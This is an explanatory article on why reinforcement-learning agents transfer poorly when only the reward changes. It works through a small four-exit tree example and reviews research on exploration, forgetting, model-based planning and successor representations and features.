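# Why reinforcement-learning agents fail to transfer when the reward changes, and what predictive representations do about it

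## What an agent learns, and what changes when the reward changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that plays a game, steers a robot or controls some other machine) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and whoever sets up the problem decides what earns it. Suppose a delivery robot has spent a year in one office building, earning reward by carrying parcels to a laboratory on the third floor, and now takes the fastest route there from anywhere in the building. Then the laboratory closes, and the parcels have to go to an archive in the basement. The building hasn't changed, and the robot has passed the archive door hundreds of times. Yet under the most common training methods it may need a lot more practice before it delivers well again, because it mostly stored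 how good each turn is for reaching the laboratory.

Transfer is the reuse of experience from one task on another. The robot's case is a narrow form of it, in which the surroundings stay the same and only the reward changes. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives two everyday examples: an animal that wants water when thirsty and food when hungry, and a manufacturer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods change. One family of methods, predictive representations, stores forecasts of where the agent will go separately from what those places are worth. The agent can then apply a new reward to the forecasts it already has. But these forecasts depend on how the agent behaves, and a new reward usually calls for new behaviour.

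### States, rewards and a small tree

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (for the robot, its position and whether it carries a parcel) and picks an action $a$. The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function $r(s)$ defines the task by giving the number that the agent collects in each state. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. As Jeen (2025) notes in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary theory assumes that both the dynamics and the task stay the same between training and testing. Here, only the reward function changes.

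The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value and a reward two steps away for 81%.

A tree with four exits is small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts at S. Going left takes it to a junction L, and going right takes it to a junction R. From L it can leave by exit A or exit B, from R by exit C or exit D. Every move succeeds, only the exits carry reward, and the episode ends there. The old rewards are A = 4, B = 0, C = 6 and D = 0. The best plan is to go right and leave by C, for a return of 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. (Barreto and colleagues count a reward on the move into a state, which is one step earlier. That would make every value at S and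 the junctions larger by a factor of 1/0.9 and would change no decision.)

### Values and the Bellman equations

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation with the first action also left to the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

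The superscript $\pi$ shows that an action's value depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the agent flips a coin at every junction, going right from S leads to C or D with equal chance, and the move is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. If the agent always picks the better exit, the same move is worth 4.86, although the reward and the tree are unchanged.

Computing a value by adding up every possible future would be hopeless in a large environment. The Bellman equation avoids it by relating each value to the values one step later:

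$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

In words, an action is worth the reward here plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. An exit has no future, so its value is simply its reward. For the best possible policy the equation takes a slightly different form, because that policy always picks the best next action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

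An agent that knows $Q^*$ does not need to plan ahead. In each state it takes the action with the highest value, which is called acting greedily. Richard Bellman showed that acting greedily on $Q^\pi$ gives a policy at least as good as $\pi$, even if $\pi$ is not optimal. Many algorithms alternate between evaluating the current policy and acting greedily on the result until the policy stops improving.

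### Learning the values, or learning the map

Usually nobody gives the agent $P$, so it has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this by correcting each guess with the guess that comes just after it. In its best-known version, Q-learning, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, arrives in $s'$, and makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

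The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the one implied by the next state, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. Suppose all estimates in the tree start at zero, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the agent goes right to C on every trip. On the first trip it finds the 6, and its estimate for taking C at R rises from 0 to 2.7, halfway to the true 5.4. Its estimate for going right at S stays at zero, because its estimates at R were still zero when it left S. The estimate at S reaches 1.215 after the second trip and 2.43 after the third, on its way to 4.86. Each trip carries the effect of a reward back by only one step. This delay is minor in a tree two moves deep but significant in a building with hundreds of steps between the loading bay and the archive.

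An agent of this sort is model-free. It stores action values, a policy, or both, but no record of where each action leads. A model-based agent learns the dynamics and the reward function and uses them to plan its behaviour. One way to plan is value iteration, which applies the optimal Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values converge. In the tree, one pass backwards from the exits is enough.

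*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between model-based and model-free learning as a trade of flexibility against computation. A model-based agent can use its model to predict almost anything about the future, given enough time. But each sweep of value iteration takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. With 10,000 states and four actions, that is 400 million operations, whereas a model-free agent chooses an action by comparing four stored values. A good model can also be hard to learn. The model-based agent has the advantage when something changes, because a local change in the world means a local change in the model. A stored value sums up a long future, so one altered reward can make many stored values wrong. The successor representation, a table of expected future visits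 to each state, is meant to provide some of the model's flexibility with little more computation than a model-free agent needs.

### One exit changes

Now let exit B pay 9 instead of 0 and leave everything else alone. The optimal action values before and after are as follows.

| Choice | Old rewards | B pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| At L, leave by A | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| At L, leave by B | 0 | 8.1 |
| At R, leave by C | 5.4 | 5.4 |
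| At R, leave by D | 0 | 0 |
| At S, go left | 3.24 | 7.29 |
| At S, go right | 4.86 | 4.86 |

One number in the reward function has changed, which changes two of the six action values and reverses two decisions. At L the agent should now leave by B, so at S it should go left, which is worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. A model-based agent that is given the new reward overwrites one entry in its reward model and plans again.

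A transfer method can do little until the agent has information about the new reward, and the table does not specify how the agent gets it. In the most convenient case, a designer might supply the whole new reward function or a short list of numbers that describes it. More often, the agent gets examples. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), the agent first trains on a fixed collection of transitions that carry no rewards. It then receives a small set of states, each labelled with its reward, and must produce a near-optimal policy without any further update to what it learned. This is zero-shot reinforcement learning, where the agent gets no practice on the new task and does no new planning.

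Even an agent that has been told the new reward may represent it only roughly. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that most zero-shot methods compress the reward function into a fixed-length vector, which may not hold all the information in the function. An agent could therefore receive a correct label for B and still act on a representation that doesn't distinguish B from similar rewards.

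In other settings the agent has to discover the change by acting. According to *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026), methods that transfer data or representations often assume that the new reward can be evaluated offline, for instance by relabelling stored transitions. The paper drops this assumption and trains a policy in advance to spread its visits widely over the states it can reach, so that the agent is more likely to find a rare reward once the real task starts.

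The four-exit tree shows why such a policy might be worth having. Suppose the agent still holds its old values and, like many learning agents, picks an action at random on one step in ten. Half of its random picks match its usual choice, so it goes left at S on only 5% of trips. At L its old values favour A, so it tries B on 5% of its visits there. It therefore reaches B about once in 400 trips. An agent that never acts at random always goes right and collects the 6 it predicted at C, so it never reaches B and sees no error that could prompt it to revise anything. Improving how that agent stores its knowledge would not help.

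### How to tell whether transfer worked

Three quantities matter most when comparing an agent that has earlier experience with one that starts from nothing: how well each performs on the new task before any new learning, how fast it improves, and how well it performs in the end. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call the gain in initial performance the jumpstart. They measure speed by the time an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. They also consider the total reward over the learning period and the proportional gain in that total from earlier experience.

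These measures can conflict, even in the tree. Under the new rewards, an agent that chooses at random earns 0.81 × 4.75, or about 3.85, on average. The old policy still earns 4.86, so the old training gives a positive jumpstart of about 1 point, although the agent takes the wrong turn at S every time and collects only two thirds of the available 7.29. The old training also slows learning if the agent has to discover the change for itself, because the experienced agent tries B on only one trip in 400, while a beginner choosing at random tries it on one in four. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier training makes performance worse. Here it affects learning speed, even though the jumpstart is positive. Final performance might show no difference, because both agents will reach 7.29 if they explore for long enough.

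Taylor and Stone find a weakness in every measure on their list. Jumpstart does not measure learning at all. Final performance is hard to interpret when it is unclear whether the agent has finished improving. Time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. An agent with the old policy reaches a target of 4.8 before learning anything, but has to find B to reach 5. The proportional gain shifts with harmless changes to the reward. If one agent collects 1,000 points over 500 episodes and the other collects 500, the gain is 100%, but giving both agents an extra point at the end of each episode lowers it to 50%. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, which seems right.

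For a change of reward, Barreto and colleagues use a stricter version of the initial test. They judge the policy that the agent follows once it knows the new reward but before any policy improvement on the new task. The agent succeeds if experience of more tasks lets it do at least as well, from every state and action, as it would have done with experience of only some of them. This definition of success rules out negative transfer, and testing before policy improvement separates the contribution of stored knowledge from what the agent learns later. The test also suits the zero-shot setting, in which the agent does no further learning on the new task. Jeen distinguishes this setting from ordinary transfer learning, which usually allows several practice episodes on the new task.

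Neither test counts the time the agent spent on earlier training. Taylor and Stone distinguish the time an agent spends on the new task from its total training time, which includes earlier tasks, and they found that most methods in their survey were evaluated only on the former. Leaving out the earlier time is reasonable for the delivery robot, which had to spend its year in the building anyway. It is less reasonable for a system that trains for a long time on reward-free data only to prepare for tasks that may never come.

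## Why ordinary value functions and policies fail under a new reward

When the reward at exit B changes to 9, an agent in the four-exit tree has only two action values to correct, one at L and one at S. With Q-learning and random actions on one step in ten, it still needs about 420 trips on average. One reason is that a stored value combines where the agent goes and the reward it gets there into a single number. The effect of a changed reward also spreads slowly to other values, and the old policy steers the agent away from the exit where the reward changed. Agents built on neural networks can have a fourth problem, because the features they learned for one reward may leave out something the next one depends on.

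### Reward and destination in one number

Suppose an agent goes right at S and then leaves by C with probability $p_C$ and by D with probability $p_D$. The value of going right is

$$Q^\pi(S,\text{right}) = 0.81\,\big[\,p_C\, r(C) + p_D\, r(D)\,\big]$$

Under the old plan, $p_C$ is 1 and C's reward is 6, so going right is worth 4.86. It would also be worth 4.86 to an agent that flipped a coin at R if C's reward were 12. Now suppose C's reward falls to 2. Going right is then worth 1.62 to the agent that always picks C and 0.81 to the one that flips a coin. An agent that stored only the number 4.86 can't compute either value, even if it is given the complete new reward function, because it didn't keep the probabilities. A stored policy contains even less information, only "right, then C".

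Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* that value functions and policies by nature cannot be shared across tasks, and note that earlier work often trained separate ones for each task. The conclusion is slightly too strong, since the old policy in the tree still earns more than a random one after B changes.

The problem persists when a neural network replaces the table. In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) trained agents in a maze of 84 open cells and switched the goal between two places every 250,000 steps. One agent, a deep Q-network (DQN) that takes in an image of the maze and outputs action values, learned the first goal but lost most of its return each time the goal moved. Two other agents stored a description of how the maze connects separately from what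 they knew about reward. One had the full description from the start, and the other built it from its own moves and kept updating it. When the goal moved, both had to relearn only which moves led to reward, and their return dipped briefly and then recovered.

The comparison favoured those two agents because one had an image encoder pretrained on every cell of the maze and the other received its exact position instead of an image. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues therefore present the result as a bound rather than a fair comparison. They also ran the agent from *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024), which learns to predict future features separately from reward. It too lost most of its return at each change, so this separation alone did not prevent the loss.

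### One step back per visit

Suppose the Q-learning agent in the tree has just found B's new reward for the first time, and its learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate. Its estimate for leaving by B at L jumps from 0 to 8.1. Its estimate for going left at S stays at 3.24, because the agent updated it on arriving at L, when the best value there was still 3.6. The agent therefore goes right as usual on the next trip. It raises its estimate for going left at S to 7.29 only when a random action takes it to L again. It goes left on 5% of trips, so this takes about 20 more trips.

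A more typical learning rate of 0.5 makes the wait longer. The first visit to B raises the estimate at L only to 4.05. That beats A's 3.6, but the agent needs three more trips through L before it prefers going left. Over those trips, its estimate for going left rises to 3.44, then 4.46, then 5.42, which finally exceeds the 4.86 for going right. If one trip in 20 goes through L, this takes about 60 trips in total.

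Many deep agents shorten this wait with experience replay, storing past transitions and training on them repeatedly. Once B's 9 is in memory, the agent can retrain on an old move from S to L and correct the value at S without moving. But the memory also holds earlier visits to B with a reward of 0. If it contains nine of those and one new visit, the average reward is 0.9 and the estimate at L settles near 0.81, far below the 3.6 for A. B looks better only when new visits make up more than four ninths of the stored visits to B. An agent that has the new reward function can relabel the stored rewards and avoid this problem, but one that learns about rewards only by collecting them has to wait for the old entries to drop out.

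*Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives recent experience more weight by multiplying each reward by a slowly growing factor before storing it. This improved performance by 11.53% on 30 Atari games and by 18.51% on eight simulated robot tasks. The reward didn't switch in these standard tasks, so the gains are only indirect evidence that stale rewards slow adaptation. Inflation also makes the network's updates larger, which could improve learning by itself.

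### Rewards the old policy never meets

The agent needs an average of 400 trips to discover the new reward, but only 20 to propagate the change in value from L to S. The time to discovery varies widely, with a 37% chance that the agent still hasn't seen the reward after 400 trips and an 8% chance after 1,000. A greedy agent never reaches the new reward, and its temporal-difference error stays at zero.

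Each further turn that the old policy avoids multiplies the wait by 20. If the new reward lay behind three such turns, the agent would find it about once in 8,000 trips and then need another 420 or so to update its value estimates back to the start. More random actions would shorten the wait, but the agent would have to take them all the time, in case the rewards changed, and would earn less as a result. An agent that acts at random on half its steps reaches B once in 16 trips, but under the old rewards it earns only 3.34 per trip, against 4.54 with random actions on a tenth of its steps.

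A loss is much easier to discover than a new opportunity. Suppose the reward at C drops to 0 and B stays at 0. With a learning rate of 1, even a greedy agent corrects the value at R on its first trip, when it gets no reward, then corrects the value at S on its second and goes left to A on its third. The maze experiment was also this easier case, because the old goal stopped giving reward when the new one appeared, so the agents had immediate evidence of a change. They also kept acting at random on a tenth of their steps. The task would probably have been harder for all of them if the old goal had kept its reward while a better one appeared elsewhere.

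Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that the current policy determines which states and outcomes the agent meets, so a failure to explore limits the evidence it has for adapting later. Storing values better does not supply the missing evidence.

### Features that fit only one reward

A neural network compresses its input into internal features rather than storing a separate entry for each state, and training tends to keep the distinctions that help with the current reward. In the tree, B and D both give no reward at first, so an agent could treat them as the same state without losing any reward. Once the reward at B changes to 9, that agent expects 9 at D as well. Going left and going right at S then both look worth 7.29, and an agent that goes right will choose D over C and receive no reward.

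Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, study this kind of compression with state abstractions, functions $\phi$ that map many states onto fewer abstract ones. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information for the agent to find the best policy. A reward-predictive abstraction has to support a correct forecast of rewards after any sequence of actions, so that for every state and every sequence

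$$\mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid \phi(s), a_1,\dots,a_t]$$

In the simplest example, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid earns a reward of 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right one. Moving right is the best policy everywhere, so a reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine cells into one state. A reward-predictive abstraction can ignore the rows but must keep the three columns separate, because the agent's distance from the reward depends on its column. If a later task rewards a different column, the one-state abstraction can't tell the agent whether to move left or right, because it doesn't record which column the agent is in.

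To test how general this is, the researchers listed all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states and scored each on one randomly chosen task, first by total reward over 20 runs of 10 steps, then by error in predicting rewards along 20 random walks of the same length. They then tried the best 5% by each score on the other tasks in the set. They did this for column worlds like the one above, for 100 random tasks with a common three-state structure, and for small mazes that varied the position of the reward and the walls. In all three sets, the groupings that best predicted rewards led to more reward on the new tasks than those selected for total reward. The advantage shrank in the mazes when only three abstract states were available, because neither kind of grouping could preserve the agent's position, which it needs to know in a maze.

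The next experiment measured how many abstractions an agent has to store. Agents had full tables of transitions and rewards for sequences of 20 tasks, and each task hid one of two abstractions. An agent that selected abstractions by prediction earned the optimal reward with two stored, while one that selected by reward needed at least four or five. In a separate test, agents had to learn five mazes by trial and error. From the third maze onwards, the reward-predictive agent reused earlier abstractions and learned faster. The reward-maximising agent did so only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

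This is indirect evidence about what happens when only the reward changes, because the dynamics usually changed too. Reward prediction would not solve the problem with B and D either. Both exits lead to the same predicted rewards under the old reward functions, so a reward-predictive abstraction could also merge them. Such an abstraction preserves the distinctions that affect rewards in the tasks so far, but a new reward can depend on other distinctions.

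### Forgetting and lost plasticity

Researchers who train deep agents on one task after another distinguish two kinds of damage. Meinert and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as new learning damaging useful earlier abilities, and loss of plasticity as earlier learning making the agent less and less able to learn. Forgetting also occurs without neural networks. They cite work by Anand and Precup showing that even an agent that stores its value estimates in a table has to overwrite old ones to keep up with current conditions. But in the tree, a table that learns about B still holds the correct 5.4 for C, whereas in a network an update for one state can change the values of many others.

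Liu and colleagues built Continual Bench, a test that changes the reward function while keeping the physics fixed. A simulated robot arm must do six tasks in turn, such as opening a door and pressing a button, with the same six objects in the scene throughout. The researchers compared soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method, with agents that learn a model of the dynamics and plan with it. The table shows each agent's average success on all six tasks at the end, and its average shortfall from perfect success on the current task during training.

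| Agent | Success on all six jobs at the end | Shortfall during training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained only on the current job | 0.69% | 67.68% |
| SAC, trained on all past data | 41.51% | 77.58% |
| Deep model with planning, trained only on the current job | 24.86% | 37.74% |
| Deep model with planning, trained on all past data | 73.09% | 30.95% |
| Online Agent (planning with a model that retains past data) | 72.93% | 27.62% |

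SAC without old data had forgotten almost everything by the end. Keeping the data and three other remedies each prevented much of the forgetting but increased the shortfall, so forgetting can't fully explain SAC's poor results. Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC's learned policy and values are hard to adapt quickly. However, the comparison favours the planners, which can apply the reward function to imagined states, and 600 episodes for six jobs is little training for a model-free method.

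The deep model's forgetting is more surprising, because the dynamics it had to learn never changed. For each new task, the arm moved to a different part of the scene, and a network trained only on the latest data became worse at predicting the rest. Changing the reward can therefore damage even knowledge that doesn't depend on it, by changing what the agent sees.

Other benchmarks make the cause harder to isolate. Continual World, a popular sequence of robot tasks, puts the positions of a door handle and a drawer handle in the same slot of the robot's input. The door handle moves in an arc and the drawer handle in a straight line, so the dynamics appear to change along with the reward. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a forward transfer of −0.294 for a network that kept training through a sequence of tasks from Meta-World, the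 suite behind Continual World. Zero would mean learning as fast as a network that starts afresh on each task. The earlier training therefore slowed the network's learning, but the tasks differed in their objects as well as their rewards.

The main evidence on plasticity also comes from tasks that differ in far more than reward. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that DQN and a stronger variant, Rainbow, could lose their ability to learn over a sequence of Atari games, until only a tiny fraction of the network's units still produced any output. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, trace the loss to churn, the unintended changes in a network's output for states outside the current training batch. As training goes on, the updates for different states become more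 alike, so it becomes harder to change one output without changing others. A long series of reward changes could plausibly have this effect, but when only the reward changes, there is much better evidence for forgetting than for lost plasticity.

A change in dynamics calls for a different treatment of old data than a change in reward does. When the dynamics change, stored transitions may no longer be accurate. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that discarding stale data helped after large permanent changes but hurt when the earlier dynamics returned. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), an agent that kept its old data recovered to a return of about 900 after gravity rose by half, while one that discarded the data levelled off near 716. When gravity doubled, discarding helped. When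 only the reward changes, stored transitions remain accurate and only their reward labels are out of date, so relabelling the data makes more sense than discarding it. An agent trained to imitate its most successful past episodes needs particular care, since an episode that was optimal before a reward switch can mislead the agent afterwards (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, 2026).

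### Planning with a learned model

If the designer tells a model-based agent that the reward at B is now 9, the agent can plan again and go straight there on the next trip. Otherwise, planning helps much less, because the agent still has to find B by chance. Planning then saves only the 20 trips needed to propagate B's new value back to S.

The Online Agent of Liu and colleagues receives a new reward function as soon as the task changes. Its model uses a large set of fixed random features and one layer of learned weights to predict how the state will change. After every step, the agent re-solves for the affected weights using running totals that summarise all its past data. This lets it avoid forgetting without storing each transition. To choose an action, it generates 150 random action sequences, simulates each for 15 steps in the model, and adds up the rewards. It then draws new sequences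 around the best tenth and repeats the process, for a total of three rounds. The robot carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before the agent plans again.

That comes to about 6,750 simulated steps for every real one, whereas SAC uses a single pass through its policy network. The plan also covers only 15 steps of an episode that can last 500, so a reward more than 15 steps away does not affect the choice of action unless the reward function gives credit for partial progress. Liu and colleagues also note that the model handles only inputs of moderate size (26 numbers on Continual Bench, with no images) and does not estimate its own uncertainty, and that the planner does not deliberately explore.

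## Successor representations and successor features

A successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state under its current policy. When the reward function changes, the agent can find that policy's new value by multiplying these predictions by the new rewards and adding up the results, so most of the computation needed for planning is already done.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation to help agents generalise from one state to another. Dayan argued that two states should have similar descriptions if similar states tend to follow them. For example, two spots on either side of an office wall may be centimetres apart but should have different descriptions if they lead to quite different places. Dayan also showed that temporal-difference learning can produce such descriptions.

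### A table of future visits

For a policy $\pi$, the successor representation has one entry for every pair of states:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The entry therefore counts future visits to $s'$ from $s$, giving later visits less weight. Starting in $s$ counts as a full visit to $s$.

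The table follows directly from the dynamics and the policy. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, $P^\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$. Multiplying this matrix by itself $t$ times gives the probability of being in each state $t$ steps later, so

$$M^\pi = I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$$

Everything after the identity matrix $I$ is $\gamma P^\pi$ times the whole series. That means $M^\pi = I + \gamma P^\pi M^\pi$, and rearranging gives

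$$M^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1}$$

Dayan's original formula had no discount factor and applied to tasks that finish in an end state, according to *dayan1993*, a page of reading notes on the paper.

The value of a state is the sum of discounted rewards along the agent's path. Grouping that sum by state instead of by time step gives

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,s')\, r(s'), \qquad\text{or}\qquad V^\pi = M^\pi r$$

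An agent can choose between actions by looking one step ahead and comparing the values of the next states, or by keeping a separate row of predictions for each action. The table below shows these rows for the start of the four-exit tree. The predictions assume the best policy for the old rewards, which goes right at S, takes A at L and takes C at R.

| From | S | L | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
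| S, going left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S, going right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

### Learning the table

An agent that has estimated $P^\pi$ can compute $M^\pi$ by inverting a matrix. It can also learn the table directly, without a one-step model. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the whole row for $s$:

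$$M(s,:) \leftarrow M(s,:) + \eta\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',:) - M(s,:)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row vector with a 1 in the position of $s$ and zeros elsewhere. The update has the same form as temporal-difference learning of values, except that state visits replace rewards.

Learning $M$ this way is also just as slow as Q-learning. Suppose each state in the tree at first predicts only itself, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the agent goes right to C on every trip. The entry for C in the row for S is still 0 after one trip, then rises to 0.2025 after two and 0.405 after three, approaching 0.81 with more trips. Multiplied by C's reward of 6, these entries give 0, 1.215 and 2.43, the same values Q-learning reached after the same trips. Splitting values into visits and rewards therefore does not speed up learning on the first task, but it helps when the reward changes, because the agent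 can keep $M$, replace the outdated entries of $r$, and multiply again.

A successor representation takes much more memory than a table of action values. An environment with 10,000 states and four actions needs 40,000 action values, but its successor representation has 100 million entries, or 400 million with a row for every state-action pair. Evaluating a state still takes fairly little computation, since it requires one multiplication for each state in the environment and no simulated steps.

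The simplest way to learn the rewards is to keep a running average of the reward received in each state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, instead treat each row of $M$ as a set of inputs and adjust each input's weight according to the error in the predicted value. Weights learned this way can produce good values while $M$ is still inaccurate, because they partly compensate for its errors.

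### When exit A pays more

Suppose the reward at A rises from 4 to 8, while B stays at 0 and C at 6. The stored row for going left contains 0.81 visits to A, so the value of going left rises from 3.24 to 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. Going right is still worth 0.81 × 6 = 4.86. An agent that has been told the new reward switches to going left on its next trip, without changing the table. This works because the stored policy already takes A whenever it reaches L. If B's reward had risen instead, the computed value of going left would have stayed at 3.24, because the row's entry for B is zero.

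An agent that has to discover the change gains less, because it must first reach A by chance. If it acts randomly on one step in ten, reaching A takes about 21 trips on average. With a learning rate of 1, the successor representation then gives the correct choice at S immediately, whereas Q-learning needs about 20 more trips.

Russek and colleagues simulated a larger version of this favourable case, based on classic experiments with rats in mazes. Their agent first wandered through a maze at random and learned $M$ for that random policy. They then placed it at the goal repeatedly, so that it learned about the reward there without travelling to it. When they returned it to the start, it could immediately use its values to follow the shortest path. A comparison agent with ordinary state values and one step of look-ahead had learned nothing about the route, and would have had to find the goal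 again by exploring. The simulation separates learning about a reward from learning how to reach it, but an agent moving around by itself usually can't learn about the two separately.

### From states to features

The successor representation's full table of visits holds far more than most tasks require. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) tested a smaller alternative in a room of 36 cells containing three kinds of object. Their agent learned one value function for each kind of object and added them together, weighted by how much each kind was currently worth. It stored 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the successor representation. The two agents earned similar rewards when the valuable object changed. Both adapted much faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning, although they still needed some retraining after each change.

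Successor features extend the same saving to action values and to any set of features. Barreto and colleagues start from the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$. The feature vector $\phi(s)$ describes the state, and the reward weights $w$ define the task. (Their features can also depend on the action and the next state.) Substituting this into the definition of an action value gives

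$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)^\top w \,\Big|\, s_0=s, a_0=a\Big] = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

where the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted sums of each feature that the agent can expect. They obey a Bellman equation in which features replace rewards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\, \psi^\pi(s',a')$$

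Any method that learns values can therefore learn $\psi$, one feature at a time. If each feature marks one state, $\psi$ is the successor representation. Barreto and colleagues point out that the agent never needs more features than there are rewarded transitions. Four features are enough for the tree, because only the exits carry reward.

Two features can be enough if the rewards change in a limited way. Let $\phi_1$ be the old reward function, which is 4 at A and 6 at C, and let $\phi_2$ be 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. The successor features are then (3.24, 0.81) for going left at S and (4.86, 0) for going right. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 4) raises A's reward to 8 and gives values of 6.48 and 4.86, the same as in the earlier calculation. These two features can express any pair of rewards at A and C, but no choice of weights can put a reward at B.

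Barreto and colleagues describe assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features as unrestrictive, because one of the features could be the reward function itself. That holds for any reward known when the features are chosen, but it is little help with an unexpected reward, which may not be a weighted sum of the agent's features.

### Fitting the reward weights

Given some states and their rewards, the agent can estimate $w$ by linear regression. It picks the weights that minimise the squared error

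$$\sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top w\big)^2$$

or adjusts them a little after each reward, using $w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[\,r - \phi(s)^\top w\,]\,\phi(s)$. This is a much easier problem than learning values, because each example contains the true answer and the agent doesn't have to rely on its own guess about later states.

The agent still needs reward samples from the right states. With the two features above, it learns from a single visit to A only that $4w_1 + w_2 = 8$. The weights (2, 0) satisfy this equation, but they also imply that the reward at C is now 12. The agent would then value going right at 9.72 and ignore the better exit it had just found. A reward sample from C resolves the ambiguity. With a separate feature for each exit, the visit to A would have changed only A's weight. Compact features let the agent apply one reward sample to many states, which speeds up learning if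 the features suit the task but can mislead the agent if it has too few samples.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms, where an agent picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, across 250 tasks, and the agent received a signal at each change. After only 200 steps of a new task, it approximated the new reward function well. The full method also used policies stored from earlier tasks. Without them, the agent still performed better at first than one that reused old policies without successor features, but the two later performed equally well. Quick re-evaluation of one policy gave the agent its early advantage, and most of the lasting advantage came from having several policies to choose between.

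### Where the features come from

In the four rooms, a designer could write down the ideal features, one for each class of object and one for the goal, but a designer has no such list for a robot with a camera. An agent can instead learn features from past rewards. Barreto and colleagues collected data from the first 20 tasks with ordinary Q-learning and trained a small neural network to predict the rewards of all 20. The tasks shared a hidden layer, and each had its own output weights. They then used the hidden layer as $\phi$.

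Agents with these learned features reached good performance sooner than the agent with the exact ones. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active over most of the space, so the agent could learn more about $\psi$ from each step. This was an easy test of feature learning, since the network's inputs contained everything needed to recover the exact features. In another test, the researchers gave the agent six extra features for objects that never gave any reward, and added random noise to all the features. Performance declined gradually but did not collapse.

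Features learned from past rewards may still leave out whatever the next reward depends on. The agent could keep refining them, but its stored predictions, $\psi$, are sums of the old features, so multiplying them by weights for the new features gives meaningless values. Barreto and colleagues therefore advise weighing any improvement in $\phi$ against the work of relearning $\psi$.

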